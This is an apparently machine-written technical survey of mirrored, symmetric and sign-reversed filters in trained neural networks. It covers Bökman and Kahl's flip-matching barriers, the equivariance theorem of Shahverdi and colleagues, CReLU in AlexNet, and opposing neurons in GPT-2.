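Olah's group found the mirror pairs in InceptionV1 by examining neurons one at a time, so their examples do not show how much of a network consists of such pairs. Bökman and Kahl tested whole networks. They flipped every filter in a trained classifier, searched for a reordering of the neurons that turns the flipped network back into the original, and measured how much accuracy the network loses because of the remaining mismatch.

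### Matching a network to its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl copy the trained network and flip all the copy's filters left to right. They then match the copy's channels (the activation maps of its filters) to the original's, using a method that Li, Yosinski and colleagues introduced in 2015. Both networks process the training images, and the method compares every channel in a layer of the copy with every channel in the same layer of the original, then picks the one-to-one assignment with the greatest overall similarity.

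Suppose a first layer has three filters: the mirror pair A = (2, −1, 0) and B = (0, −1, 2) from the three-pixel example, and C = (−1, 2, −1). Flipping all three turns A into B and B into A, and leaves C unchanged because it is symmetric. Swapping the first two channels then restores the layer exactly. If the layer had (0, 3, 0) instead of B, the flipped A would have no good match.

From the second layer on, a filter contains a separate kernel for each input channel. Suppose a neuron applies the kernel (1, 0, 0) to channel A and (0, 0, 1) to channel B. Flipping the kernels gives (0, 0, 1) for A and (1, 0, 0) for B, and swapping A and B restores the original. The neuron is symmetric, although neither of its kernels is. For a whole layer the condition is

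flip(W) = P₁ W P₀ᵀ,

where W contains all the kernels, P₀ reorders the input channels and P₁ reorders the output channels. (The ᵀ stands for the transpose, which undoes a reordering.) If neither P₀ nor P₁ moves any channel, every kernel must be symmetric. If both swap every channel with a partner, the layer consists entirely of mirror pairs, as in a group-equivariant network designed for flips.

Bökman and Kahl show the 64 first-layer filters of two VGG11 networks, small convolutional classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Training penalized one network for giving different outputs for an image and its flipped version. Each of its filters is either nearly symmetric or closely matches the mirror image of another filter. The other network was trained on randomly flipped images without this penalty. Its filters follow the same pattern, but the mirrored pairs match less closely.

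### Why training should produce pairs

The argument for pairs starts from a conjecture by Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues about networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They proposed that the neurons of most such networks can be reordered so that averaging the weights of any two of these networks does not reduce performance. Separately trained networks would then differ mainly in the order of their neurons.

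Suppose a network starts with random weights and a second network starts with the same weights flipped. The first trains on a sequence of images, and the second trains on the flipped versions. Every correction to the second network mirrors the correction to the first, so the two remain exact mirror images. If flipped images are as common as unflipped ones, and the random starting weights favour neither direction, the two training runs are equally likely. The mirror image of a trained network is therefore as likely a result of training as the network itself. According to the conjecture, some reordering should bring the two networks close together, which gives the flip condition in every layer.

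This argument has three heuristic steps. The first applies the conjecture to a network and its own mirror image. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) states the conjecture that two trained networks can be reordered successfully "with high probability". If that means two independent runs, the conjecture does not guarantee the same for a network and its mirror image, since each determines the other. The version of the conjecture about a set of networks avoids this problem. If 95 per cent of trained networks belong to the set, a network's mirror image also has a 95 per cent chance of belonging, so both belong at least 90 per cent of the time.

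The conjecture also implies only that averaging the weights reduces accuracy very little, whereas the flip condition requires the weights themselves to match. For example, a channel that later layers don't use can have any filter without affecting accuracy.

Finally, the reordering has to undo itself when applied twice, as a flip does. Bökman and Kahl find this intuitive but do not prove it, and they note that near-identical filters can prevent it. With three nearly identical symmetric filters, the matching could send the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. They therefore state their conclusion as a separate conjecture, that most convolutional networks trained on images that are as likely to appear flipped as unflipped will be close to group-equivariant networks.

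### The interpolation barrier

To measure how close a network comes, Bökman and Kahl average each of its weights with the corresponding weight of its flipped and reordered copy. They then compute

barrier = (average accuracy of the two networks − accuracy of the merged network) / average accuracy of the two networks.

In the three-filter layer above, averaging without reordering would turn both A and B into (1, −1, 1), which no longer distinguishes left from right. After reordering, the average reproduces A and B exactly. A filter without a mirrored twin loses its direction regardless of order, and the merged network usually becomes less accurate. The matching method may miss the best reordering, which would make the measured barrier too high.

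Averaging also weakens the signal when two filters are similar but not identical. If their outputs each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, their average has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/4 = 0.8. Bökman and Kahl correct this with REPAIR, a method by Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues that rescales each merged channel so that its statistics match the average of the original two.

One of the networks is a ResNet50, a deeper convolutional classifier, trained on ImageNet. The network and its flipped copy each have an accuracy of 80.3 per cent, and the merged network has 75.9 per cent. Merging lowers accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, so the barrier is 4.4/80.3, or about 5.5 per cent. Without REPAIR, the merged network has an accuracy of 73.1 per cent, and the barrier is about 9 per cent.

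### Augmentation against an invariance penalty

For the main comparison, Bökman and Kahl trained 24 VGG11 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10 and kept between 18 and 24 after discarding failed runs. The invariance error in the table is the distance between a network's outputs for an image and for its flipped version, relative to the average size of the outputs.

| Training or design | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier with own mirror image | Barrier between two separate networks |
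|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 87.9% | 0.410 | 5.0% | not reported |
| Flipped images | 90.1% | 0.282 | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Flipped images, invariance penalty | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Flipped images, penalty after the first fifth of training | 90.2% | 0.126 | 1.3% | not reported |
| Pairs built into every layer | 89.9% | 0.000 | 0.1% | 6.6% |

The invariance penalty reduces the barrier from 4.0 to 0.2 per cent. It applies only to the network's final outputs and does not require the hidden layers to contain mirrored filters. This is good evidence that a convolutional network trained to ignore flips does so through mirrored pairs of filters and symmetric filters in every layer.

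Training on flipped images alone has a much smaller effect, reducing the barrier from 5.0 to 4.0 per cent. Networks trained without flipped images were already fairly close to their mirror images, since a merged network that guessed at random would have a barrier of almost 90 per cent. This is probably because animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 face both ways even without augmentation.

A network also merges more easily with its own mirror image than with a separately trained network, though with ordinary augmentation the barriers are close, at 4.0 and 5.1 per cent. Networks with built-in pairs show that the two barriers measure different things, since each matches its own mirror image almost perfectly but two of them merge worse than two ordinary networks do. The permutation conjecture, if true, would explain mirror pairs, but pairs can exist even when separately trained networks merge poorly.

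On ImageNet the gap is larger. Two ResNet50s trained with labels, one using an older recipe and the other a newer one, lost 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points respectively when merged with their mirror images. Jordan and colleagues had reported a loss of 20 points for two separately trained ResNet50s, though their training and merging may not match exactly. When Bökman and Kahl added the invariance penalty to the older recipe, the barrier fell from 3.8 to 0.5 per cent.

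Four ResNet50s that learned their features without labels, by training to recognise altered versions of the same image, fit the pattern less well. Their training included flips, but their barriers ranged from 8 to 17 per cent. One of them, DINO, had a lower invariance error than the older supervised network (0.169 against 0.228) but a barrier of 16.6 per cent. Bökman and Kahl call the result curious and do not explain it. A moderately low invariance error therefore does not establish that a network has mirrored filters.

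In ordinary VGG11s, some of the matched channels are symmetric filters and others form pairs. According to Bökman and colleagues, classifiers often learn more symmetric features than paired ones, whereas networks that describe distinctive points in an image so that they can be found in another image often learn equal numbers of each. In preliminary attempts, VGG11s built with the observed mixture did no better than those built with pairs alone.

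### What raises and lowers learned equivariance

In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi introduced an earlier way to measure learned equivariance, by fitting a linear map from a layer's activations for an image to its activations for the transformed image. This map can mix all the channels, so a layer can pass their test without any mirrored filters. Bökman and Kahl match all the layers together and allow only reorderings of the channels, since ReLU rules out any other mixing apart from rescaling.

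In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert look for a match for each channel separately. They record the channel's map for a transformed image, then find the channel in the same layer whose map for the original image, transformed in the same way, correlates best with it. They test shifts and quarter turns, but not flips. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, random cropping, which shifts the picture, increased equivariance to shifts from the middle layers onwards, while random flipping had no clear effect. Augmentation therefore seems to increase equivariance mainly to the transformations it includes.

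They also trained networks on handwritten digits in three versions: upright, rotated with the usual labels, and rotated with a separate label for each combination of digit and angle. Rotation equivariance was about the same in all three until the late layers. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance, so the networks represented rotated features in separate channels more than they learned symmetric features. Labeling, which determined mirror tuning in Farzmahdi's experiment, may therefore have little effect on early filters.

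Evidence conflicts on how network size affects symmetry. Bruintjes and colleagues found that smaller networks learn more equivariance by testing shifts in networks with 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as many channels per layer. A wider layer offers more candidates for a good match, which should have favoured the wider networks, so the search for matches does not explain the result. But Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, noticed that drastically reducing a network's capacity makes its weights less symmetric.

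Alsallakh and colleagues measure the symmetry of the average kernel in a layer. Reordering channels does not change an average, so any layer that satisfies the flip condition must have a symmetric average kernel. A layer can also have a symmetric average without satisfying the condition. For example, the kernels (3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2) have a symmetric average but include no mirrored pair. The score also covers all the rotations and reflections of a square. In classifiers trained on ImageNet, most layers had high scores after training but not before, and random flipping increased symmetry further. The different measures could account for the disagreement about size. Another possible explanation is that a moderately small network benefits from compact, regular features, while a very small one has no room for both members of a pair.

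Studies from 2026 found that augmentation increases equivariance, but they defined equivariance differently. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) tested small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In a ResNet-18, augmentation with these transformations raised the equivariance score in deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and the invariance score in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. During ordinary training, both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes over the data.

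*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) found that the SEIS equivariance score drops if a transformation also mixes channels. Mirror pairs should be affected in the same way, because a flip exchanges their channels. Schlesinger and colleagues instead compare which inputs have similar activations before and after all the inputs are transformed. Swapping channels does not change this pattern, so a perfect mirror pair counts as equivariant. For a small fully connected network given sets of points with an exact rotation symmetry, the mismatch was 0.46 before training, 0.042 after training without rotated copies and 0.009 after training with them. Across six tasks and several architectures, augmentation usually increased equivariance in the last layer. Colouring greyscale pictures was an exception, which they attribute to the task's dependence on texture.

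In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, Bruintjes and colleagues found that the intermediate layers were less equivariant to shifts and rotations than those of convolutional networks. After the layer that averages over positions, however, the transformer had the highest rotation equivariance of the six models. In the SEIS measurements, a transformer's invariance score stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06 at every depth, while one convolutional network reached 0.28.

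A transformer may not need mirrored features. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes represented as sets of points. The transformers learned to ignore rotations and reflections from relatively few transformed copies. Attention scores determine how much each point draws on every other point, and they can depend on products of coordinates that a reflection leaves unchanged. For example, the points (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and their reflections (−1, 2) and (−3, 1) give (−1) × (−3) + 2 × 1 = 5. The attention patterns of a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape barely changed when the researchers rotated new shapes.

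In theory, augmentation alone may not be enough to make an individual network equivariant. Earlier proofs of equivariance relied on averaging over many trained networks. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) extends them to single networks by combining augmentation with regularisation, an additional constraint on the weights during training.

### Invariant networks without mirrored filters

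Bökman and Kahl also give cases in which an invariant network does not satisfy the flip condition. The simplest has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which takes only the first input and has an outgoing weight of zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs does not change it, but the hidden neuron is neither symmetric nor part of a pair. This exception depends on the neuron being redundant, since setting its incoming weights to zero makes the layer symmetric without changing the function.

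Similarly, the second layer of an ordinary trained VGG11 contains many filters that are almost zero, and the matching method cannot identify which ones belong together. In the networks with built-in pairs, where the correct partners are known, such near-zero filters were the main cause of wrong matches.

A network can also be too small to hold a mirror pair. Suppose a single ReLU neuron, with output a·ReLU(wx), has to compute |x|. Its output is the same for x and −x only if it is zero everywhere. With w = 1 and a = 1, the neuron breaks the symmetry and is correct for positive x but wrong for negative x. If x and −x are equally likely, this halves the average error compared with an output of zero. Two neurons can compute |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and they form a mirror pair.

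A larger network may also lack a mirrored partner for a filter if the feature it detects always occurs in both orientations. Bökman and Kahl give the example of elephant skin, whose texture often runs in several directions within one photograph. Omitting the partner leaves a channel free for another texture. Ordinary photographs would not reveal the omission, but an artificial image with the texture in only one direction would.

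An image width that is an even number, which may also cause asymmetry in the dog-head circuit, prevents mirrored filters from pairing exactly. In a row of six, a layer that halves the resolution may read positions 1, 3 and 5. After the image is flipped, it reads what were originally positions 6, 4 and 2. In a row of seven, it reads positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 either way. ImageNet networks usually take images 224 pixels wide, and the width is even each time a ResNet50 halves it. If the images are 225 pixels wide instead, the later widths are 113, 57, 29 and 15, so the width is odd at each halving.

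With the invariance penalty, increasing the image width from 224 to 225 pixels reduced a ResNet50's invariance error from 0.070 to 0.002 and its barrier from 0.5 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. Almost all the asymmetry left by the penalty therefore came from the image size. With ordinary augmentation, the barrier was higher at 225 pixels (5.6 per cent) than at 224 (3.8 per cent), although Bökman and Kahl describe the larger size as lowering it. Part of this difference may be chance, because they trained the 225-pixel network themselves and compared it with a published one. Either way, image size does not explain why augmentation alone leaves the pairs imperfect.

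Alsallakh and colleagues found the same defect in average kernels, which become much less symmetric at the layers that halve the resolution. When their input has an even width, these layers meet the border of zeros around the image only at the left and top. Training on 225-pixel images reduced the asymmetry. The researchers also retrained a network that labels every pixel, using a method that does not treat the border as part of the image. The share of pixels that kept the same label after a flip rose from 91.4 to 93.6 per cent, while accuracy barely changed.

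### The permutation conjecture since its publication

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa soon found support for the conjecture by Entezari and colleagues. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), they were the first to merge two independently trained ResNets with no barrier. They also gave a counterexample showing that the architecture alone does not guarantee such a merger, so the result depends on how training selects among the possible weights.

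The barriers of 5 per cent between VGG11s and 20 points between ResNet50s show that merging often fails in practice, but they do not refute the conjecture, because it applies only to sufficiently wide networks and the search may have missed a suitable reordering. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that researchers have used the conjecture's name for different claims. It defines weaker and stronger versions, none of which is equivalent to the original, and notes that nobody had formally stated the strong version before. A successful merger of two networks therefore supports a claim about pairs, but does not show that a whole set can be reordered to fit together.

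Bökman and Kahl suggest their own conjecture as a stepping stone to the permutation conjecture, since it is weaker and easier to test. Making a network's mirror image requires no second training run, and in networks with built-in pairs the correct reordering is known in advance. The permutation conjecture is also no longer the only explanation for mirrored filters, because a later theorem by Shahverdi and colleagues derives them for identifiable networks that are exactly equivariant.

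## Mirrored and sign-reversed filters in small fully connected networks

Bökman and Kahl's argument for mirrored filters depends on a conjecture about training. In January 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues published a proof that does not involve training. It concerns a network whose output respects a symmetry, such as a classifier that gives a photograph and its mirror image the same scores. If the network's weights are identifiable, every layer must respect the symmetry too, apart from neurons that do not affect the output. They illustrated the theorem with small, mostly fully connected networks. In a fully connected network, each first-layer filter covers the whole image, so one can look for mirrored copies by displaying the filters as pictures.

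### From the whole network to its layers

The proof compares the network with a copy in which every first-layer filter is mirrored. Mirroring the filters has the same effect as mirroring the input image, because a filter only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the products. So if the classifier gives the same scores for an image and its mirror image, the copy computes the same function as the original.

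By identifiability, two tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only in the order and signs of the neurons in each hidden layer. Mirroring the first-layer filters must therefore give the same filters in a different order, possibly with some signs reversed.

The second layer has the same weights in both networks. Mirroring the image reorders this layer's inputs and, by identifiability, can affect its outputs only by reordering them and changing signs. The second layer is therefore equivariant. The same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the output, which mirroring does not change. If the output is an image that should be mirrored along with the input, the altered copy also mirrors the weights of the last layer.

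In the formal statement, G is a group of transformations of the input and output, and fᵢ is the map computed by layer i with weights θᵢ. Suppose that f(gx; θ) = g f(x; θ) for every g in G and every input x, and that θ is identifiable. Then each g has a corresponding parameter symmetry kᵢ(g) of every hidden layer, and all layers satisfy

fᵢ(kᵢ₋₁(g) x; θᵢ) = kᵢ(g) fᵢ(x; θᵢ).

For the first layer's input and the last layer's output, k(g) is the given transformation g itself.

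Identifiability here also requires that only one choice of parameter symmetries connects two equivalent settings. Therefore kᵢ(gh) = kᵢ(g)kᵢ(h), so the hidden symmetries combine just as the transformations of the image do. Since flipping an image twice restores it, applying the reordering twice must also restore the original order, a step that Bökman and Kahl had left unproved.

The theorem requires exact equivariance and gives no bound on how far a layer can deviate when the whole network is only approximately equivariant. It also does not determine which parameter symmetries a layer will use, so it does not predict how many filters will be symmetric and how many will form pairs. Shahverdi and colleagues also leave out skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and are common in modern networks.

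### Inactive and redundant neurons

Some neurons can break a layer's symmetry without affecting the output, like the neuron with an outgoing weight of zero in Bökman and Kahl's example. Shahverdi and colleagues call such neurons inactive. In their example, a network with two inputs has two hidden neurons, with filters (1, 1) and (2, 3) and outgoing weights −2 and 0. Changing the second filter to (0, 0) makes the layer symmetric.

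A redundant neuron repeats another neuron in its layer, up to a change of scale or sign that the activation function allows. Suppose a tanh layer has two neurons with the filter (2, 1), each with an outgoing weight of 3, and one neuron with the filter (1, 2) and an outgoing weight of 6. Swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged, but no reordering of the neurons can match the two copies with the single neuron. Merging the copies into one neuron with an outgoing weight of 6 produces an exact mirror pair.

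The theorem therefore needs only weak identifiability, which means that the weights can be obtained by adding inactive or redundant neurons to a smaller identifiable network. The filter (2, 3) above fails even this condition, but (0, 0) meets it. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that, under mild assumptions about the activation function, every weight setting is equivalent to a weakly identifiable one. This has been proved for tanh, for a broad family of sigmoid-like functions, for sufficiently high powers, and for networks with hidden layers of equal width and no activation function.

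Proving that almost all weight settings are identifiable would not be enough. Random weights practically never compute an exactly symmetric function, so the exceptions could include every symmetric network.

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a procedure for checking whether two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. The procedure removes every redundancy that makes a network reducible, makes the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the neurons. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the procedure gives the same result for both. The paper also suggests that training may favour weights that make some neurons redundant, although random weights almost never do.

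### The mirror in a tanh network

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and no biases,

f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁ · x) + a₂ tanh(w₂ · x) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙ · x).

Let M be the mirror, which exchanges pixels on the left with pixels on the right. Since wᵢ · (Mx) = (Mwᵢ) · x, the condition f(Mx) = f(x) becomes

a₁ tanh((Mw₁) · x) + … + aₙ tanh((Mwₙ) · x) = a₁ tanh(w₁ · x) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙ · x).

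Suppose that every neuron contributes, so that no aᵢ or wᵢ is zero, and that no filter equals another filter or its negative. Sussmann's theorem then says that the two sides contain the same neurons up to order and sign. For every neuron i there must be a neuron j and a sign s, either 1 or −1, such that

Mwᵢ = s wⱼ and aᵢ = s aⱼ.

This leaves four cases:

- If j = i and s = 1, then Mwᵢ = wᵢ, so the filter is symmetric.
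- If j ≠ i and s = 1, the filter has a mirrored twin with the same outgoing weight.
- If j ≠ i and s = −1, the filter has a mirrored and negated twin with the opposite outgoing weight.
- If j = i and s = −1, the filter is antisymmetric, meaning that mirroring it reverses its sign. Then aᵢ = −aᵢ, so aᵢ = 0 and the neuron does not contribute.

For example, a neuron with the filter (2, 1) and outgoing weight 3 needs a partner with either the filter (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3 or the filter (−1, −2) and outgoing weight −3. Either partner works because of tanh's sign-flip symmetry.

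If the signs of all a tanh neuron's starting weights are flipped, they stay flipped throughout an otherwise identical training run. So if the starting weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, mirrored twins with and without a sign flip should be about equally common.

Antisymmetric filters can contribute in a deeper network. Let h be the activation of a neuron with an antisymmetric filter, so that mirroring the image changes h to −h. If the next layer computes tanh(h + 1) + tanh(−h + 1), the result is about 1.52 when h = 0 and about 1.37 when h is either 0.5 or −0.5. The second layer therefore responds to how much the two sides of the image differ, whichever side is brighter. In the theorem's terms, a flip reverses the sign of one neuron in the first layer and swaps two neurons in the second.

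### Filters learned from CIFAR-10

To see whether trained filters look like this, Shahverdi and colleagues trained four-layer fully connected networks on random image crops from CIFAR-10, resized to 14 × 14 pixels. The first layer had 64 neurons and used either tanh or GELU. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. The next two layers always used GELU. Some networks were classifiers, and others were autoencoders, which were trained to reproduce the input image.

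The researchers trained the networks for 1,000 passes over the data, randomly mirroring some images. In the second half of training, they added an equivariance loss. For a classifier, this loss penalised differences between f(x) and f(Mx), the outputs for an image and its mirror image. For an autoencoder, it penalised differences between f(x) and the mirror image of f(Mx). They also used strong weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, to make the filters easier to distinguish.

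The researchers then sorted the 64 first-layer filters of each network into categories. The following table shows what each category means for equivariance. Tanh allows both reordering and sign changes, while GELU allows only reordering.

| First-layer filter | Effect of mirroring the image | Equivariant with tanh? | Equivariant with GELU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Its total stays the same | Yes | Yes |
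| Has a mirrored copy | The two totals swap | Yes | Yes |
| Has a mirrored, negated copy | The two totals swap and change sign | Yes | Only if the layer also has the mirrored copies |
| Antisymmetric | Its total changes sign | Yes | Only if it also has a negated copy |
| Has a negated copy but no mirrored partner | Neither filter has a match | No | No |

The tanh networks used a combination of symmetric filters, mirrored copies, and copies that were both mirrored and negated, as expected from the theorem. The GELU networks, especially the autoencoder, had many filters with only a negated copy. Filters that fit none of the categories went into a sixth group.

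This evidence is qualitative. Shahverdi and colleagues show the sorted filters as pictures but do not report how many fall in each category or compare the networks with ones trained without the equivariance loss. They describe the networks' performance as modest. The tanh networks do not strictly test the theorem because their later layers use GELU, for which identifiability can fail.

One could measure the match by recording each filter's highest similarity to a mirrored filter, ignoring signs in the tanh networks. The same measurement between filters from two separately trained networks would provide a baseline. Random noise would be too easy to beat, because image filters tend to be smooth and may resemble each other by chance.

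### Attention heads that swap

Shahverdi and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with an attention layer in place of the first fully connected layer. Attention computes a weighted average over parts of the input, with weights that depend on the input. The layer divided the image into 2 × 2 patches and had eight heads, each with its own parameters for computing the weights. Learned position vectors encoded where each patch was.

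When the researchers mirrored the input image, the attention pattern of most heads was approximately mirrored too. The first and fifth heads also swapped roles, like a mirror pair of neurons, so the first head's pattern for the mirrored image resembled the fifth head's mirrored pattern for the original. Each of the other heads was its own mirror partner, like a symmetric filter.

Reordering the heads in an attention layer, like reordering the neurons in an ordinary layer, leaves the function unchanged if the weights applied to their outputs are reordered to match. A head outputs a vector rather than a number, and applying any invertible linear map to that vector is also a parameter symmetry if the next layer reverses it.

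We don't know whether the theorem covers this layer, because nobody has proved identifiability for deep networks with ordinary attention. Shahverdi and colleagues cite a proof only for single-head networks with linear attention, a simplified version. Their figure shows only where the heads attend. If heads 1 and 5 are true partners, one fixed linear map should turn head 5's output for any image into head 1's output for the mirror image. Fitting that map on some images and testing it on others would give a quantitative check.

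### How ReLU and GELU escape the theorem

The negated copies in the GELU networks come from an identity that holds for both ReLU and GELU. Writing s for either function,

s(x) − s(−x) = x.

Both ReLU and GELU satisfy f(x) − f(−x) = x. With ReLU, x = 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and x = −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3. With GELU, the difference is xΦ(x) + xΦ(−x), which equals x because Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1. A pair of neurons with opposite filters and opposite outgoing weights can therefore pass on a weighted sum of the inputs as if there were no activation function. Since a linear layer allows any invertible mixing of its neurons, such pairs can respect a symmetry without containing any mirrored filters.

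Suppose a ReLU network has two inputs, and its four hidden neurons have the filters u, −u, v and −v, where u = (1, 0.5) and v = (0, 0.5). With outgoing weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, it computes

u · x + v · x = (x₁ + 0.5x₂) + 0.5x₂ = x₁ + x₂.

Swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged, but swapping the entries of u gives (0.5, 1), which is neither one of the four filters nor a positive multiple of one. The activations are 5, 0, 1 and 0 for the input (4, 2), and 4, 0, 2 and 0 for (2, 4). These lists are not reorderings of each other, although the output is 6 in both cases. The same weights compute the same function with GELU.

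The example shows that a network can compute a symmetric function with weights that have no corresponding symmetry, so an interpreter may find no mirrored filters in it. The function does not need an asymmetric layer, though, because two neurons with the filters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and outgoing weights of 1 and −1 could compute x₁ + x₂ symmetrically.

This explains why the GELU autoencoder has so many sign-reversed pairs. Its task is to copy the image, so it benefits from bypassing the activation function. A layer of 64 neurons could use 32 pairs to pass on 32 weighted sums of the pixels, and many different sets of 32 filters would carry the same information. If the later layers preserve all of this information and the output is exactly equivariant, every mirrored filter must be a weighted sum of the original filters, even if it matches none of them individually. Measuring how well weighted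 sums of the layer's filters reconstruct each mirrored filter would test this in the trained autoencoder.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022), in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, had already found a way to recover the symmetry. They rewrite the network as

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ · x + bₙ) + c · x + d,

where every filter has length 1 and no two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are equal or opposite. The linear term c · x absorbs what the sign-reversed pairs passed on. After a fixed rule chooses between each filter and its negative, these weights are unique up to order. If the function is invariant, the transformation must reorder the remaining filters, possibly with sign changes. In the four-neuron example no filters remain, and c = (1, 1) is symmetric.

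In this form, an antisymmetric ReLU filter can contribute even with one hidden layer. The function |x₁ − x₂| equals 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂). The input (5, 2) gives 6 − 3 = 3, and (2, 5) gives 0 + 3 = 3. Swapping the inputs changes both terms, but the changes cancel. The filter is written as (1, −1) for readability, and rescaling it to length 1 would not change the result.

The theory of deeper ReLU networks is less complete. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every ReLU network with at least two neurons in its input layer and each hidden layer has identifiable parameter settings, and that these settings remain identifiable under small changes. They also constructed networks that have a continuous range of equivalent weights, beyond those produced by reordering and rescaling, even though no smaller version can compute the same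 function. Removing unnecessary neurons is therefore not always enough to make a ReLU network identifiable. They do not say how often training leads to identifiable weights.

### Reading a sign-reversed pair

To interpret a sign-reversed pair, one has to consider its outgoing weights as well as its filters. Let z = w · x, and let the two neurons have outgoing weights a and b to the same neuron in the next layer. With ReLU, their joint contribution is

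a ReLU(z) + b ReLU(−z) = ((a − b)/2) z + ((a + b)/2) |z|.

The first term is linear and changes sign with z, while the second depends only on the size of z. If b = −a, the second term disappears and the pair contributes az, like a single linear unit with weight a. If b = a, the first term disappears and the pair contributes a|z|, which depends only on how far z is from zero. With a = 3 and b = −1, the contribution is 2z + |z|, which gives 6 for z = 2 and −2 for z = −2.

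The linear term is the same for GELU, but |z| becomes z · erf(z/√2), where erf is the error function. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives this expression for two GELU neurons with opposite input weights and equal outgoing weights. The expression is close to |z| at z = 3, where it is about 2.99, but well below |z| at z = 0.5, where it is about 0.19.

One neuron in the next layer may use the linear part while another uses the size. An analyst can check which parts are used by adding and subtracting the pair's two lists of outgoing weights. If the sum is small compared with the difference, a single signed feature describes the pair well. For example, the difference in brightness between left and right can replace separate features for "left brighter than right" and "right brighter than left". If both are large, the pair carries two quantities that need separate descriptions.

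The linear identity also requires opposite biases. If both ReLU neurons have a bias of −1, the difference ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(−z − 1) is zero for z between −1 and 1, and 2 for z = 3. The pair still represents a signed quantity, but it sets small values to zero. With ReLU, the two filters may differ in length, because one can rescale each neuron before comparing outgoing weights. GELU has no rescaling symmetry, so the filters must have the same length for the cancellation to be exact.

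With tanh, the pair always reduces to one neuron, since a tanh(z) + b tanh(−z) = (a − b) tanh(z).

### Opposite filters in AlexNet

Researchers had noticed sign-reversed filters ten years earlier in convolutional networks. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) scaled every AlexNet filter to length 1 and matched it with the most nearly opposite filter in its layer. Many first-layer filters had a partner with roughly the same pattern but reversed signs. The similarities between matched filters were far more negative than those between random filters, but the difference shrank steadily through the five convolutional layers.

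Shang and colleagues suggested that the pairs compensate for ReLU, which discards negative totals. A network that needs both the positive and the negative values of z has to learn two filters. They therefore introduced concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, which outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) for every filter. When they used CReLU in the first four layers of another ImageNet classifier, the filters in those layers were no more opposed than random ones, and the error rate fell from 41.8 to 39.8 per cent, though the network had somewhat more parameters. On CIFAR-10, a CReLU network with half the usual number of filters and half the parameters had an average error of 9.4 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for the ReLU network.

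The pairs disappear with CReLU, which is good evidence that they were compensating for the negative values ReLU discards. However, some may also have been mirror pairs. The mirror image of the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) is (1, 0, −1), which is also its negative, so CReLU supplies the mirrored filter too, and the pairs would disappear under either explanation. A stripe filter such as (−1, 2, −1) is its own mirror image, so mirroring cannot explain why it would be paired with its negative. Counting only pairs of such symmetric filters would therefore test ReLU's role more cleanly.

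Shang and colleagues also checked whether later layers use the two halves of a CReLU filter as a single linear quantity. If they did, the outgoing weights of the two halves would be exact negatives, and their correlation would have a magnitude of 1. The average correlation in the first seven layers ranged from 0.13 to 0.46, only somewhat higher than for unmatched filters. Using the absolute value |z| throughout the first nine layers raised the ImageNet error to 43.3 per cent, so the sign matters too. Most pairs in this network therefore cannot be replaced by either a linear term or an absolute value. Shang and colleagues did not report outgoing weights for the pairs that AlexNet learned by itself, which could be closer to linear.

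### Opposite output weights in GPT-2

The sign-reversed pairs reported in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, differ from these. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports two neurons in a replication of GPT-2 medium whose outgoing weights point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. The neurons are in different layers, and the paper does not report that their incoming weights are opposite.

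One of the neurons makes the model less certain about the next token (a word or part of a word), and the other makes it more certain. Before predicting the token, the model rescales its final activation vector to a standard size. The first neuron adds a large component to this vector that has almost no direct effect on token scores. After rescaling, the rest of the vector is smaller, so the scores move closer together and the prediction becomes less certain. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at higher values, average uncertainty rose strongly, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. Raising the other neuron's activation had the opposite effect on uncertainty. The researchers found a similar pair in GPT-2 small.

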